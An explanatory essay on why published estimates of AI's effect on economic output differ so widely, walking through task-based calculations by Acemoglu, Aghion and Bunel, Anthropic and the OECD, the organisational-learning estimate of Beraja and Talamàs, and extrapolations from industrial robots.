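# Why macroeconomic and firm-knowledge estimates of AI's effect on output differ, and what each can measure

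## What "AI's effect on output" can mean

Since 2024, economists have published widely differing estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output. One of the lowest is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which adds up the savings AI brings on individual work tasks. It estimates a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, and Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. At the high end, *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies* (Beraja and Talamàs, 2026) calculates that AI could double US output by letting young firms learn early what established firms took decades to find out.

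The second figure is about 150 times the first, but the two papers contradict each other less than that ratio suggests, because they estimate different things. Acemoglu forecast one kind of productivity over one decade, based on evidence about software that people were already using. Beraja and Talamàs calculated how much larger the economy would eventually be if a technology helped firms learn faster. The exact quantity a study tries to estimate is called its estimand, and differences in estimands explain much of the gap between the published figures. The rest comes from differences in data and assumptions.

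### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Labour productivity is usually GDP per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, 2025).

Suppose that firms in an economy acquire 10% more computers, vehicles and other equipment, and that nothing else changes. If the owners of capital receive 40% of all income, the usual accounting rule puts the gain in output at about 4%. Labour productivity also rises by about 4%, because the same workers produce more. TFP does not change, because the additional equipment explains the whole gain. If the same workers instead found a better way of working and produced 4% more with the same equipment, labour productivity and TFP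 would both rise by 4%.

AI can raise output by accumulating as a further form of capital or by raising TFP, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) separates the two effects. A TFP forecast therefore leaves out part of the gain in GDP. For example, in an interview with Lichtenberg (*Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, 2026), Acemoglu put the ten-year TFP gain at roughly 0.55% and the corresponding rise in GDP at 1% to 1.5%.

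The doubling, by contrast, measures output. Beraja and Talamàs attribute only about a quarter of it to TFP, and most of the rest to a larger number of active firms. Their TFP gain is therefore about 28%, which is around forty times Acemoglu's upper figure rather than 150 times. Even this comparison needs care, because they treat firms as an input to production alongside labour. A statistician who counted only labour and capital would record nearly all of the increase as TFP, since the same workforce would be producing twice as much.

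### Levels, growth rates and ten-year totals

A study measures AI's effect against a counterfactual, which is the situation without AI or with a different use of it. In an imaginary economy, output would grow by 2% a year without AI. AI might change this path in two ways. It might make output 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, with the gain arriving evenly over ten years and growth then returning to 2%. Economists call this a level effect. Or it might permanently raise growth from 2% to 3%, which is a growth effect.

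| Years from now | Output without AI ($ million) | With a 10% level effect | With growth of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 30 | 181 | 199 | 243 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |

After ten years, AI has added $12 million to annual output, the difference between $134 million and $122 million. The rest of the increase from $100 million would have happened without AI. Nobody could yet tell from the output figures which kind of effect was at work, because output has grown by about 3% a year in both cases. Forty years later, the gap between the two cases is very large. For this reason, the National Academies consider the slope of productivity more important than its level in the long run.

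Both headline figures are level effects. Acemoglu's 0.66% is the accumulated gain after ten years. The doubling comes from comparing two versions of the economy, one with faster learning. When Beraja and Talamàs allow for background growth, faster learning still raises the level rather than the growth rate.

A total gain *g* over *T* years is equivalent to an annual growth rate of (1 + *g*)^(1/*T*) − 1. A 0.66% gain over ten years is therefore 0.066% a year, or about 0.07 percentage points, the figure in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of these estimates. Dividing by ten gives the same rounded figure for gains this small but overstates the annual rate for large ones. For example, an economy that doubles in ten years grows by 7.2% a year, not 10%.

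The number of years matters as much as the total. The MIT Stone Center compares Acemoglu's estimate with the scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the mildest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7%, similar to Acemoglu's estimate, but it takes only six years, so the annual rate is 0.12 points instead of 0.07. The doubling has no annual rate because it has no date. Spread over 25 years, it would add about 2.8% a year, and over 50 years about 1.4%. *AI's economic impact may lie in codifying organizational knowledge* (2026), an article from Talamàs's business school, IESE, calls the timing uncertain because it depends on how quickly companies adopt AI.

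Forecasts of AI's effect on output often appear side by side even when some are annual rates and others are cumulative totals. A Princeton (2026) summary of work by the economist Nick Bloom and coauthors illustrates the range of forecasts with 10–20% annual growth, from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 0.5% additional growth over a decade, from Acemoglu. Amodei's figure is a yearly rate for the whole economy, while Acemoglu's is a ten-year total for AI's contribution alone. Ten years of 10% growth would leave output about 113% higher than ten years at a 2% baseline. On a common scale, the two forecasts are therefore at least 113% and 0.5%, which is a wider gap than the original figures suggest.

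A sceptic about growth rates may still accept that AI could have a very large effect on the level of output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Growth of 5% a year instead of 2% would double output relative to the counterfactual in about 24 years, so their position does not rule out the doubling that Beraja and Talamàs describe.

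Current GDP figures can do little to settle how much AI adds to output. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (about 1.1% over the three months), up from 2.2% in the second. That increase of 2.1 percentage points is thirty times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu's estimate implies.

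### Forecasts, ceilings and the tools they assume

Acemoglu's figure is a cautious forecast that gives an upper limit. The doubling is closer to a ceiling, because Beraja and Talamàs assume that young firms start with the know-how they would otherwise reach only at maturity, and that founders avoid every type of business that would have closed early. They also leave out adoption costs and the transition period. The full doubling requires skipping more than four decades of learning. With maturity set at 20 years, the gain is 60%, and at five years it is a little over 20%. These years refer to how much learning firms skip, not to when the gain will arrive.

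Korinek and colleagues offer a different kind of estimate, a set of scenarios to 2030 that work out what would follow if AI capabilities advanced at a given pace. AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth under modest change, while growth reaches 15% a year under extreme change. They do not predict that either scenario will happen, so the 15% is a conditional result and not a forecast.

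The technology under study also differs. Acemoglu multiplied existing estimates of how many tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on them. Those estimates predate the paper's first release in 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites evidence that new models complete longer and longer software tasks. Better tools are a reason to revise Acemoglu's inputs, though in the June 2026 interview Acemoglu kept to much the same total. Beraja and Talamàs used no measurements of AI to calculate the doubling, only 2023 Census records of the size and closure rates of American business establishments. A more capable model might therefore bring the economy closer to that ceiling, or bring it there sooner, but would not change the ceiling itself.

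Studies also differ in whose output they measure. A gain on one task may not raise the firm's output, and a gain at one firm may not raise the country's. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found large productivity gains from AI in programming, but these only partly carried through to released software because other steps still depended on human effort. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. A study that counted lines of code would therefore report a very different effect of the same tools from one that counted apps in use.

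Building AI is also different from using it. A data centre adds to investment spending while it is under construction, whether or not its AI ever makes another business more productive. Carollo and colleagues report a sharp rise in data-centre investment and small effects on aggregate productivity so far. Imports can offset this investment in GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Neither Acemoglu nor Beraja and Talamàs set out to measure this spending.

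### What a firm knows

The larger estimate depends on the idea that two firms with the same labour and capital can produce different amounts because one has learned more about how to do the work. For example, a courier firm might have delivered parcels in one city for twenty years, with thirty vans, thirty drivers and two dispatchers. A newcomer could buy the same vans and hire the same number of people, and would probably still deliver fewer parcels a day. The older firm's dispatchers know which hospital entrance accepts deliveries after four o'clock, which customers are never ready on time, and how much extra time to allow on a wet Friday. Its drivers load in an order that no single person devised. Because the two firms have equal labour and capital, the difference in parcels delivered is a difference in total factor productivity (TFP).

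Economists use the term "organisation capital" for this stock of productive knowledge, routines and practices. It belongs to the firm, and others cannot easily buy it. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) defines it as durable, firm-specific knowledge that comes from learning by doing and makes production more efficient. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) refers to practical insights that are hard to codify.

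Codification means turning such knowledge into a form that a firm can store and pass on. Companies have long done this through manuals, training systems and franchising. The courier firm could ask its senior dispatcher to write a handbook, but the dispatcher may be unable to explain a good decision. IESE describes how AI could avoid this problem by detecting patterns in what people do, so that nobody has to explain what they know first. A system trained on years of delivery records might suggest to a new driver the route that a veteran would have chosen.

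Codified knowledge also spreads more easily between firms. Employees change jobs, and suppliers and consultants carry methods from one client to the next, so the newcomer may end up with much of the knowledge that only the older firm once had. The city then gets more deliveries from the same vans and drivers, while the older firm may well earn less. The accounts of the firm that first codified its knowledge would then be a poor guide to the effect on output.

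Organisational learning, as Beraja and Talamàs use the term, includes finding out whether a firm's business is viable as well as building up organisation capital. The newcomer may need three years to discover that the city has too little demand for a second courier. With a good enough forecast before opening, the money and the people would have gone elsewhere.

AI could also reduce what firms know. Ide points out that if AI lets senior workers do more on their own, firms may offer fewer of the entry-level jobs in which the next generation acquires its expertise. If software replaces the courier firm's junior dispatcher, the firm saves money immediately but doesn't see the loss of expertise until the senior dispatcher retires.

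### Two bottom-up methods

Estimates based on firms' knowledge and the low macroeconomic estimates are both "bottom-up", in that they build a figure for the whole economy from more detailed evidence, so the label does not distinguish them. An estimate like Acemoglu's starts with evidence on particular tasks and adds the savings together. Beraja and Talamàs start with records of establishments, grouped by age, and use a model of how firms enter, grow and close to reach a figure for the economy.

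The two kinds of estimate count different changes. Suppose that AI cuts the time a clerk at the courier firm spends answering customers' emails. The firm now performs an existing task at lower cost, and a task-based estimate values that saving and adds it to similar savings elsewhere. Now suppose that AI gives a new driver the judgement of an experienced one, or warns a would-be founder against entering a hopeless market. The firm has gained knowledge, and the effects extend to how many parcels thirty vans can deliver and which firms survive. Avoided closures do not appear in a list of existing tasks. Acemoglu's method accordingly holds so long as AI's small-scale effects take the form of cost savings and productivity improvements on tasks.

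The same improvement can appear in both task-based and knowledge-based estimates, so adding the two risks counting some gains twice. Beraja and Talamàs cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive on average, with the least experienced gaining most. A task-based estimate could include the 14% as a saving on support work. Beraja and Talamàs read the same result as evidence that AI can capture the unwritten habits of a firm's best agents and pass them to the others.

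## Adding up savings on individual tasks

A task-based estimate of the gain in TFP is the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. Estimates by four research groups since 2024 range from about 0.07 to 1.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year. They use most of the same arithmetic, so the gaps between them can be traced to particular numbers.

### Why the gain equals share times saving

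The multiplication comes from Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by that gain times the activity's sales relative to GDP. For many activities at once, the gains add up:

Δ ln TFP ≈ Σᵢ (salesᵢ ÷ GDP) × Δ ln Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of activity i, and Δ ln is a change in logarithms, which for small changes is almost the same as a percentage change.

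In the imaginary economy with an output of $100 million, firms spend $2 million a year answering customers' emails. If AI cuts the cost of each answer by 10%, the same answers cost $1.8 million, and the labour and equipment this frees can produce $200,000 worth of other things. Output rises by 0.2%, which is the 2% share times the 10% saving.

Firms will also change their behaviour, for example by answering more emails now that each one is cheaper, but this adds little. Before AI arrived, they had already spent money on emails up to the point where another dollar would have done as much good elsewhere. If they now answer 5% more, at a cost of about $100,000, the first extra answer is worth about 10% more than it costs and the last is worth no more than it costs. The extra answers are therefore worth about 5% more than they cost on average, which adds about $5,000 to the original saving of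 $200,000. Economists call the $200,000 the first-order effect, and the theorem covers only that.

The example also shows three conditions for the shortcut to work. First, the saving must be small, because the part the shortcut neglects grows much faster than the saving. Second, firms must already be using labour and capital efficiently. If a seller with market power charges far more than its costs, customers buy too little, and AI that increases sales is worth more than the cost it saves. Third, the activity must already exist, since a product nobody sells yet has a share of zero.

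Acemoglu applied a version of the theorem to tasks instead of industries.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The share of tasks that AI could affect comes from exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated whether AI could make each task listed in O\*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do, substantially faster. Acemoglu took the version of these ratings that the researchers had coded with help from the language model GPT-4, averaged them by occupation, and weighted each occupation by its share of the national wage bill. By this measure, AI could affect about 20% of US labour tasks. Exposure scores don't show when AI would affect a task or how large the saving would be, and they don't fully separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks on which it would help a worker.

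A firm will not use AI on a task where the system costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) found that computer vision, software that interprets images, was worth its cost in 23% of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu applied this 23% to every kind of AI. Multiplying it by the share of labour tasks exposed to AI gives 4.6% of all labour tasks.

For the saving on those tasks, he averaged two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%), to get 27%. This is a saving on labour only. Since firms also pay for equipment and premises, he scaled it down by the share of labour in each industry's costs and arrived at an overall saving of 14.4%. The implied labour share is about 53%. The whole calculation is then:

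0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu's total rose to around 0.9% when he either added a programming experiment with larger gains or allowed for cheaper computer chips. He estimated a larger gain in GDP, because firms invest more when productivity rises. That gain is 0.93% to 1.16% if the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, and up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. But the additional investment comes out of consumption, so people are not better off by the same amount.

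His lower figure, 0.53%, allows for the difference between tasks that are easy and hard to learn. The experiments covered easy ones, where it is clear what a good result looks like. In a hard task the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and no objective measure of success exists for AI to learn from. It has to learn mostly from what people doing similar work decided, and Acemoglu expects smaller gains as a result. He classed at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and supposed that hard ones would yield a quarter of the saving:

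0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53%

The corresponding gain in GDP is 0.90%. Acemoglu calls these assumptions speculative, and no measurement supports the figure of one quarter. But that figure makes little difference, because the total would still be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks.

### Larger inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence, and their central estimate was about ten times as high:

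0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years

This is 0.68 percentage points a year. They took the labour share of 0.57 from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper, so their estimate differs from his in the other three inputs. Their exposed share is three times his, their share of profitable tasks 2.2 times and their saving 1.5 times. The exposed share therefore matters most, and changing it alone would raise Acemoglu's result from about 0.7% to 2.1%.

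The share of tasks exposed to AI is also the input with the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel cite two studies that rated tasks and reached similar figures, 19.9% and 18.5%. The 60% figure comes from a third study, by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), which looked at the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel then treat a share of tasks as a share of GDP. They consider this reasonable as long as exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. Later OECD work found considerable concentration, with 50% to 80% of tasks exposed in fields such as finance and software and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

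Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. They object that the 23% holds only at the prices of the time, and the cost of computing had been falling by about 22% a year. If that continued for ten years, computing would cost about 8% of what it did at the start, and Svanberg and colleagues project that about half of the exposed tasks would then be worth automating. If costs fell by 50% a year instead, the share would reach about 80%. These projections cover only computer vision, and Aghion and Bunel expect other kinds of AI to advance faster.

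Aghion and Bunel got the higher saving of 40% by adding the programming study, with a gain of 56%, which Acemoglu had left out of his main estimate. For customer support, they also used the gain of about 25% that workers reached after some months with the tool, instead of the overall average of 14%. They estimated 0.07 points a year using the lowest defensible value for every input, the same as Acemoglu's estimate, and 1.24 using the highest.

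Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used records of actual use instead of experiments. Both work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI, and how long it took with AI. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%. TIME reported that, extended to the whole US economy, these savings came to an additional 1.8% of labour productivity growth a year, or 1.1% of TFP growth.

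*AI Economics* (2026), an online comparison of the two estimates, points out that Anthropic and Acemoglu used the same accounting framework, so one estimate can be translated into the terms of the other. Anthropic's gain of 1.1% a year is about 11% over ten years. With a labour share of 0.6, an 80% saving on labour lowers the total cost of a task by 48%. To produce the 11% gain, AI would have to bring that saving on about 23% of all labour tasks. This is close to the 20% that Acemoglu counts as exposed to AI, but he assumes firms use AI on only 23% of those exposed tasks, while Anthropic's estimate requires them to use it on practically all of them. The estimates differ because Anthropic's assumes a saving three times as large and much wider adoption, and hardly at all because of how many tasks AI can help with.

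The 80% figure is less reliable than an experimental result. Claude estimated the times itself, without information about the user's skill or the rest of the work. Anthropic tested such estimates on software engineering tasks with recorded times and found their accuracy promising, but that doesn't establish how accurate they are for legal or office work. People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and presumably choose ones they expect it to do well. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning tasks at random.

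Anthropic later accounted for tasks that Claude did not complete successfully, which cut its estimate of 1.8% by about half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Among requests that businesses sent through their own software, Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks shorter than an hour and about 45% of those longer than five hours. In ordinary conversations, where users can correct Claude along the way, success declined much more slowly as tasks got longer. Models released since then complete longer tasks, so the correction should shrink as models improve.

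### What the OECD model adds

In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), do the same multiplication separately for each sector. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth.

For each sector, they multiply the saving on a task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the share of firms that adopt it. They base their adoption rates on earlier technologies. In the low scenario, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, similar to the spread of electricity. In the high scenario, 40% do, as with computers and the internet, and AI can also help with more tasks because firms have built additional software around it. In the later *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence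 in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues use S-shaped adoption paths, in which use spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slows once most firms have the technology. They count only firms that use AI in their core business, which excludes occasional uses such as help with an email. They expect 30% to 60% of American firms to meet this definition by 2034.

The low scenario uses the same 23% for adoption as Acemoglu and draws on the same exposure ratings, but its result is nearly four times as high, about 2.5% over ten years against 0.66%. Most of the difference comes from two accounting choices.

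Filippucci and colleagues assume a saving of 30% on each task and do not scale it down by the labour share. They reason that a programmer who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office space sooner, so the saving applies to capital as well as labour. Acemoglu's 27% becomes 14.4% after scaling, so skipping this step roughly doubles the result. Their reasoning is reasonable for programmers, but it fits less well where equipment is the bottleneck, as in a hospital where doctors write their notes faster but the scanner runs no faster.

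The rest comes mainly from links between sectors. A bank buys legal advice and software, so its costs fall when lawyers and software firms become more productive, even if it never uses AI itself. Since firms sell to one another as well as to final customers, total sales in an economy are well above GDP, and the weights in Hulten's theorem add up to more than one. Filippucci and colleagues apply the productivity gain to everything a sector uses, including the goods and services it buys from other sectors, so in effect AI saves materials too. Under this assumption, a bakery whose staff answer emails faster would also use less flour per loaf. If AI saves only labour and capital, the links still pass lower costs from one sector to the next, but they do not multiply the total gain.

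The model also allows for movement between sectors, which can reduce the gain. When one sector becomes much more productive than the others, its prices fall. If customers do not buy much more of what it makes, its share of the economy shrinks, and further improvements there raise overall productivity by less. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. Filippucci and colleagues cite American manufacturers of computers and electronics, whose TFP rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007 while their share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

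In this model, keeping workers in the fast-improving sector makes the problem worse. If legal work became twice as fast and every lawyer stayed in the profession, clients would buy all the extra legal work only at very low prices. Some of those lawyers would produce things people want more if they moved to jobs that AI has not improved. Filippucci and colleagues therefore find smaller gains in the scenarios where labour and capital cannot change sectors and demand hardly responds to price.

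*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), by the same team, covers 65 American industries and raises the upper estimate to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. Another OECD paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), extends the approach to trade between countries and finds that productivity gains vary widely among them. The earlier study of the G7 (seven large advanced economies) estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where the finance and software industries are smaller and fewer firms use AI.

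| Estimate | Exposed tasks | Adoption on exposed tasks | Saving on each task | TFP growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, low | Varies by sector | 23% | 30% of all costs | 0.25 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, high | Varies by sector, with added software | 40% | 30% of all costs | 0.6 |
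| Tamkin and McCrory | Tasks found in conversations | Broad | 80% of working time | 1.1 |

### Large savings

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, so it can be inaccurate for a saving as large as 80%. Suppose AI cuts the cost of answering an email by 80% in the economy that spends $2 million on emails. If firms answer the same number as before, they save $1.6 million, and output rises by about 1.6%. If they keep spending the same share of their money on emails and answer five times as many, output rises by about 3.3%. The gain depends on how much use people have for more of what has become cheaper, which the simple multiplication does not account for.

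Percentage gains from different experiments are not directly comparable, because some experiments report the time saved and others the additional output. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to their 2026 article, Filippucci, Gal and Schief note that a worker who needs 40% less time can complete 67% more tasks an hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.67. Earlier estimates, including those of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel, treated a 40% time saving and a 40% rise in output as equivalent. Across the seven experiments that Filippucci and colleagues review, the average gain is 37% as originally reported and 57% when every result is expressed as additional output.

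This correction changes Acemoglu's estimate only slightly. Converting the results of both his experiments into logarithms, the form in which the theorem applies, raises the 27% to about 32% and the total from 0.66% to about 0.78%. The effect on Anthropic's figure is much larger. An 80% time saving means five times as many tasks an hour, and the logarithm of five is 1.6, twice the 0.8 used in the translation above. AI would therefore need to affect only about 11% of labour tasks, rather than 23%, to raise TFP by 1.1% a year.

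If AI could do every task that people now do, at no cost, every other input to the simple version of the formula would be 100%. With Aghion and Bunel's labour share of 0.57, the formula would then give a gain of 57%, and it could never give a doubling of output, whatever the evidence on tasks. The estimate is too low because people would find many uses for free labour, and the formula leaves them out by keeping each task's share fixed.

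### New products and research

Products that do not exist yet have no share of GDP, so the sum leaves out their value. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks, which he defines to include better ways of organising production, could raise productivity more than savings on old ones. He leaves these effects out of the 0.66%, along with improvements to work that machines already do, such as better automatic detection of computer security threats.

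Acemoglu also doubts that all new tasks would be beneficial. Some AI products, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, may earn revenue while doing harm. Research on social media found that users were willing to pay for an app but would have preferred that nobody had it. Acemoglu uses this research to construct an example in which AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while reducing welfare by 0.72%. He describes the calculation as very speculative, but it is still a reason not to assume that everything missing from the estimate would make AI more valuable.

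AI's use in research is a larger omission. Answering emails faster raises output once, but finding new ideas faster could keep raising it. Acemoglu, writing in 2024, left this out because he did not think large scientific advances from AI were likely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also left it out, and say their estimate of 0.68 points may therefore be a lower bound. They think AI could permanently raise the growth rate by helping to produce ideas, but consider the size and timing too uncertain to estimate. They also point out that even if AI proposes millions of new materials, somebody must still test them.

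*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, because the paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects in general but sets aside the most important ones. The objection is fair if one reads 0.66% as a forecast of AI's total effect. It is weaker against the narrower claim that savings on existing tasks, at the rates found in early experiments, add up to a small number.

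### Tasks that depend on one another

Multiplying a share by an average saving treats tasks as separate, but one task often supplies the material for the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete to produce anything. A person can either do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain, and a person then checks only the final result.

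Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI handles the three middle steps as a chain, the data scientist checks only the report. Suppose each of the five steps takes 20 minutes by hand, and checking takes 10 minutes whether AI has done one step or three. Suppose also that AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and that the data scientist asks it to try again after each failure. The chain of three then succeeds 73% of the time, so checking takes about 14 minutes on average. With the two manual steps, the whole job takes about 54 minutes instead of 100.

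If AI is equally good at three steps, but these are the first, third and fifth, a person has to take over between them. Every AI step then needs its own check, and the job takes about 73 minutes. AI can do 60% of the steps in both cases, but it saves 46% of the time when those steps are next to each other and only 27% when they are not. A calculation based on the share of exposed steps would estimate the same saving for both.

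Chains can also lead firms to use AI on steps that a person does better. If such a step lies between two that AI does well, giving it to a person breaks the chain and adds another check, so a firm may prefer to accept a few more failures. Chains also mean that small improvements in AI may bring almost no gain until the model is reliable enough to complete a longer chain, when the gain may be large. The average saving in an early experiment could therefore be a poor guide to later savings, even on the same tasks.

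Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas by combining exposure ratings with Anthropic's records of which tasks people use Claude for. They found that AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than would happen by chance. When similar steps appeared in different jobs, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the steps on either side. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of them. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model order them, but they got consistent results from business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence. These findings are a good reason to distrust exposure as a measure of the gain from AI, but they don't provide an alternative estimate, because they cover where people use AI and not how much more they produce with it.

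Tasks can also be difficult for reasons outside the task. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who must work out the official starting dates of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of it may be confidential or contradictory. The paper calls this organisational difficulty, as opposed to technical difficulty, which is how hard a task is when all the information and authority are at hand.

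If the calculation takes 10 minutes and collecting the information takes three hours, an 80% saving on the calculation saves 8 minutes out of 190, or about 4%. Experiments on writing or programming usually give people everything they need, so they measure the saving on the 10 minutes. The same is true of most tests of AI models. Of 522 prominent benchmarks that Barres and colleagues examined, only 118, or 23%, were presented as covering any organisational aspect of work. They conclude that few people have measured AI on this kind of work, not that AI is bad at it. An AI agent that could also collect the information would save far more time than the experiments suggest. Speeding up some tasks may also leave others as bottlenecks for the whole economy, but that concerns the step from firms to GDP.

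### Savings from older models

The seven experiments that Filippucci and colleagues review tested tools from 2020 to 2023, and the basic exposure ratings describe what language models could do in 2023. In their main scenarios, Filippucci and colleagues still keep the saving at 30% for all ten years. They regard this as conservative because several of the experiments found better quality as well as faster work, and because more powerful models may bring larger gains.

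Work by the economists Jones and Tonetti suggests that a saving measured at one date could miss most of the benefit. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their historical data. At that rate, if a task costs the same by either method today, a machine would do it in ten years for about $74 for every $100 a person would cost. An experiment would therefore measure no saving today and a 26% saving in ten years.

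A better model can raise three inputs at once by saving more time on tasks that AI already does, helping with tasks that were previously out of reach, and becoming worth paying for in more firms. Because the inputs multiply, doubling all three would multiply the result by eight. But higher test scores alone don't justify assuming that each input will double, because the time saved on a task cannot exceed 100% and people still have to check the work.

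### What the formula is good for

Acemoglu describes the exercise as illustrative and does not claim that its inputs are accurate. In his view, its main merit is that a simple framework imposes discipline on forecasts. Anyone who finds 0.66% implausible has to say which input is wrong and what should replace it. That is harder with a forecast that AI will resemble electricity, because the whole disagreement is about whether the comparison is a good one.

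Readers can check the assumptions only for effects the formula includes. They can look up the source of the 23% and object that it describes computer vision, but the formula has no such number for research or new products. Leaving those out gives the same total as assuming they contribute nothing.

Within those limits, the formula shows that faster adoption alone cannot close the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. If every firm used AI on every exposed task, with his other inputs unchanged, Acemoglu's estimate would rise to 2.9% over ten years, or slightly less than 0.3 points a year. To close the gap, AI would also have to help with many more tasks or save much more on each.

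## Extrapolating from robots, computers and electricity

In a historical extrapolation, a forecaster picks an earlier technology, estimates how much it added to productivity growth, and assumes that AI will add a similar amount, after a similar delay and for a similar number of years. This requires no evidence about AI, so the result depends heavily on which technology the forecaster picks. Published estimates for earlier technologies range from about 0.35 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

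### Industrial robots

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, studied 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that the growing use of industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the whole period. They also found that robots raised TFP and lowered the industries' output prices. Seamans and Furman, in *The Time to Focus on AI's Impact is Now*, used this kind of robot data, with the figure rounded to 0.4 points, to infer what AI might do.

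*Robots at Work*, an earlier working paper by Graetz and Michaels (2015), describes the data. The International Federation of Robotics counts deliveries of machines that move in at least three axes and that users can reprogram for different jobs. Graetz and Michaels used these counts to estimate the number of robots per million hours worked in 14 industries in each country, assuming that a tenth of the robots wore out every year. On average, this number rose from 0.58 to 1.48. Robot prices roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell by about four fifths after adjusting for quality.

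Productivity grew faster where robot use grew faster, but this doesn't prove that robots were the cause. An industry that was doing well for some other reason would also have had more money to spend on robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore used instruments, which are measures that predict robot use but should have no other connection with recent productivity. One was the share of each industry's hours in the United States in 1980 that went to jobs robots could at least partly do by 2012. Productivity growth after 1993 cannot have affected that share. The other was the share of an industry's tasks that involve reaching and handling.

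Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran the analysis using the original code and found that much of the effect came from comparing industries that use robots with industries that hardly use them. Carmakers bought far more robots than schools did, but the two also differ in other ways, such as how much foreign competition they face. Economists usually deal with this by comparing each industry only with the same industry in other countries, but these instruments don't allow that because they have the same value for an industry in every country. When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only manufacturing and mining, the effect of robot use on labour productivity halved and the total contribution fell by about a third, which would reduce the 0.36 points to about 0.24. The smaller effect was statistically significant only when they allowed for the age of the workforce.

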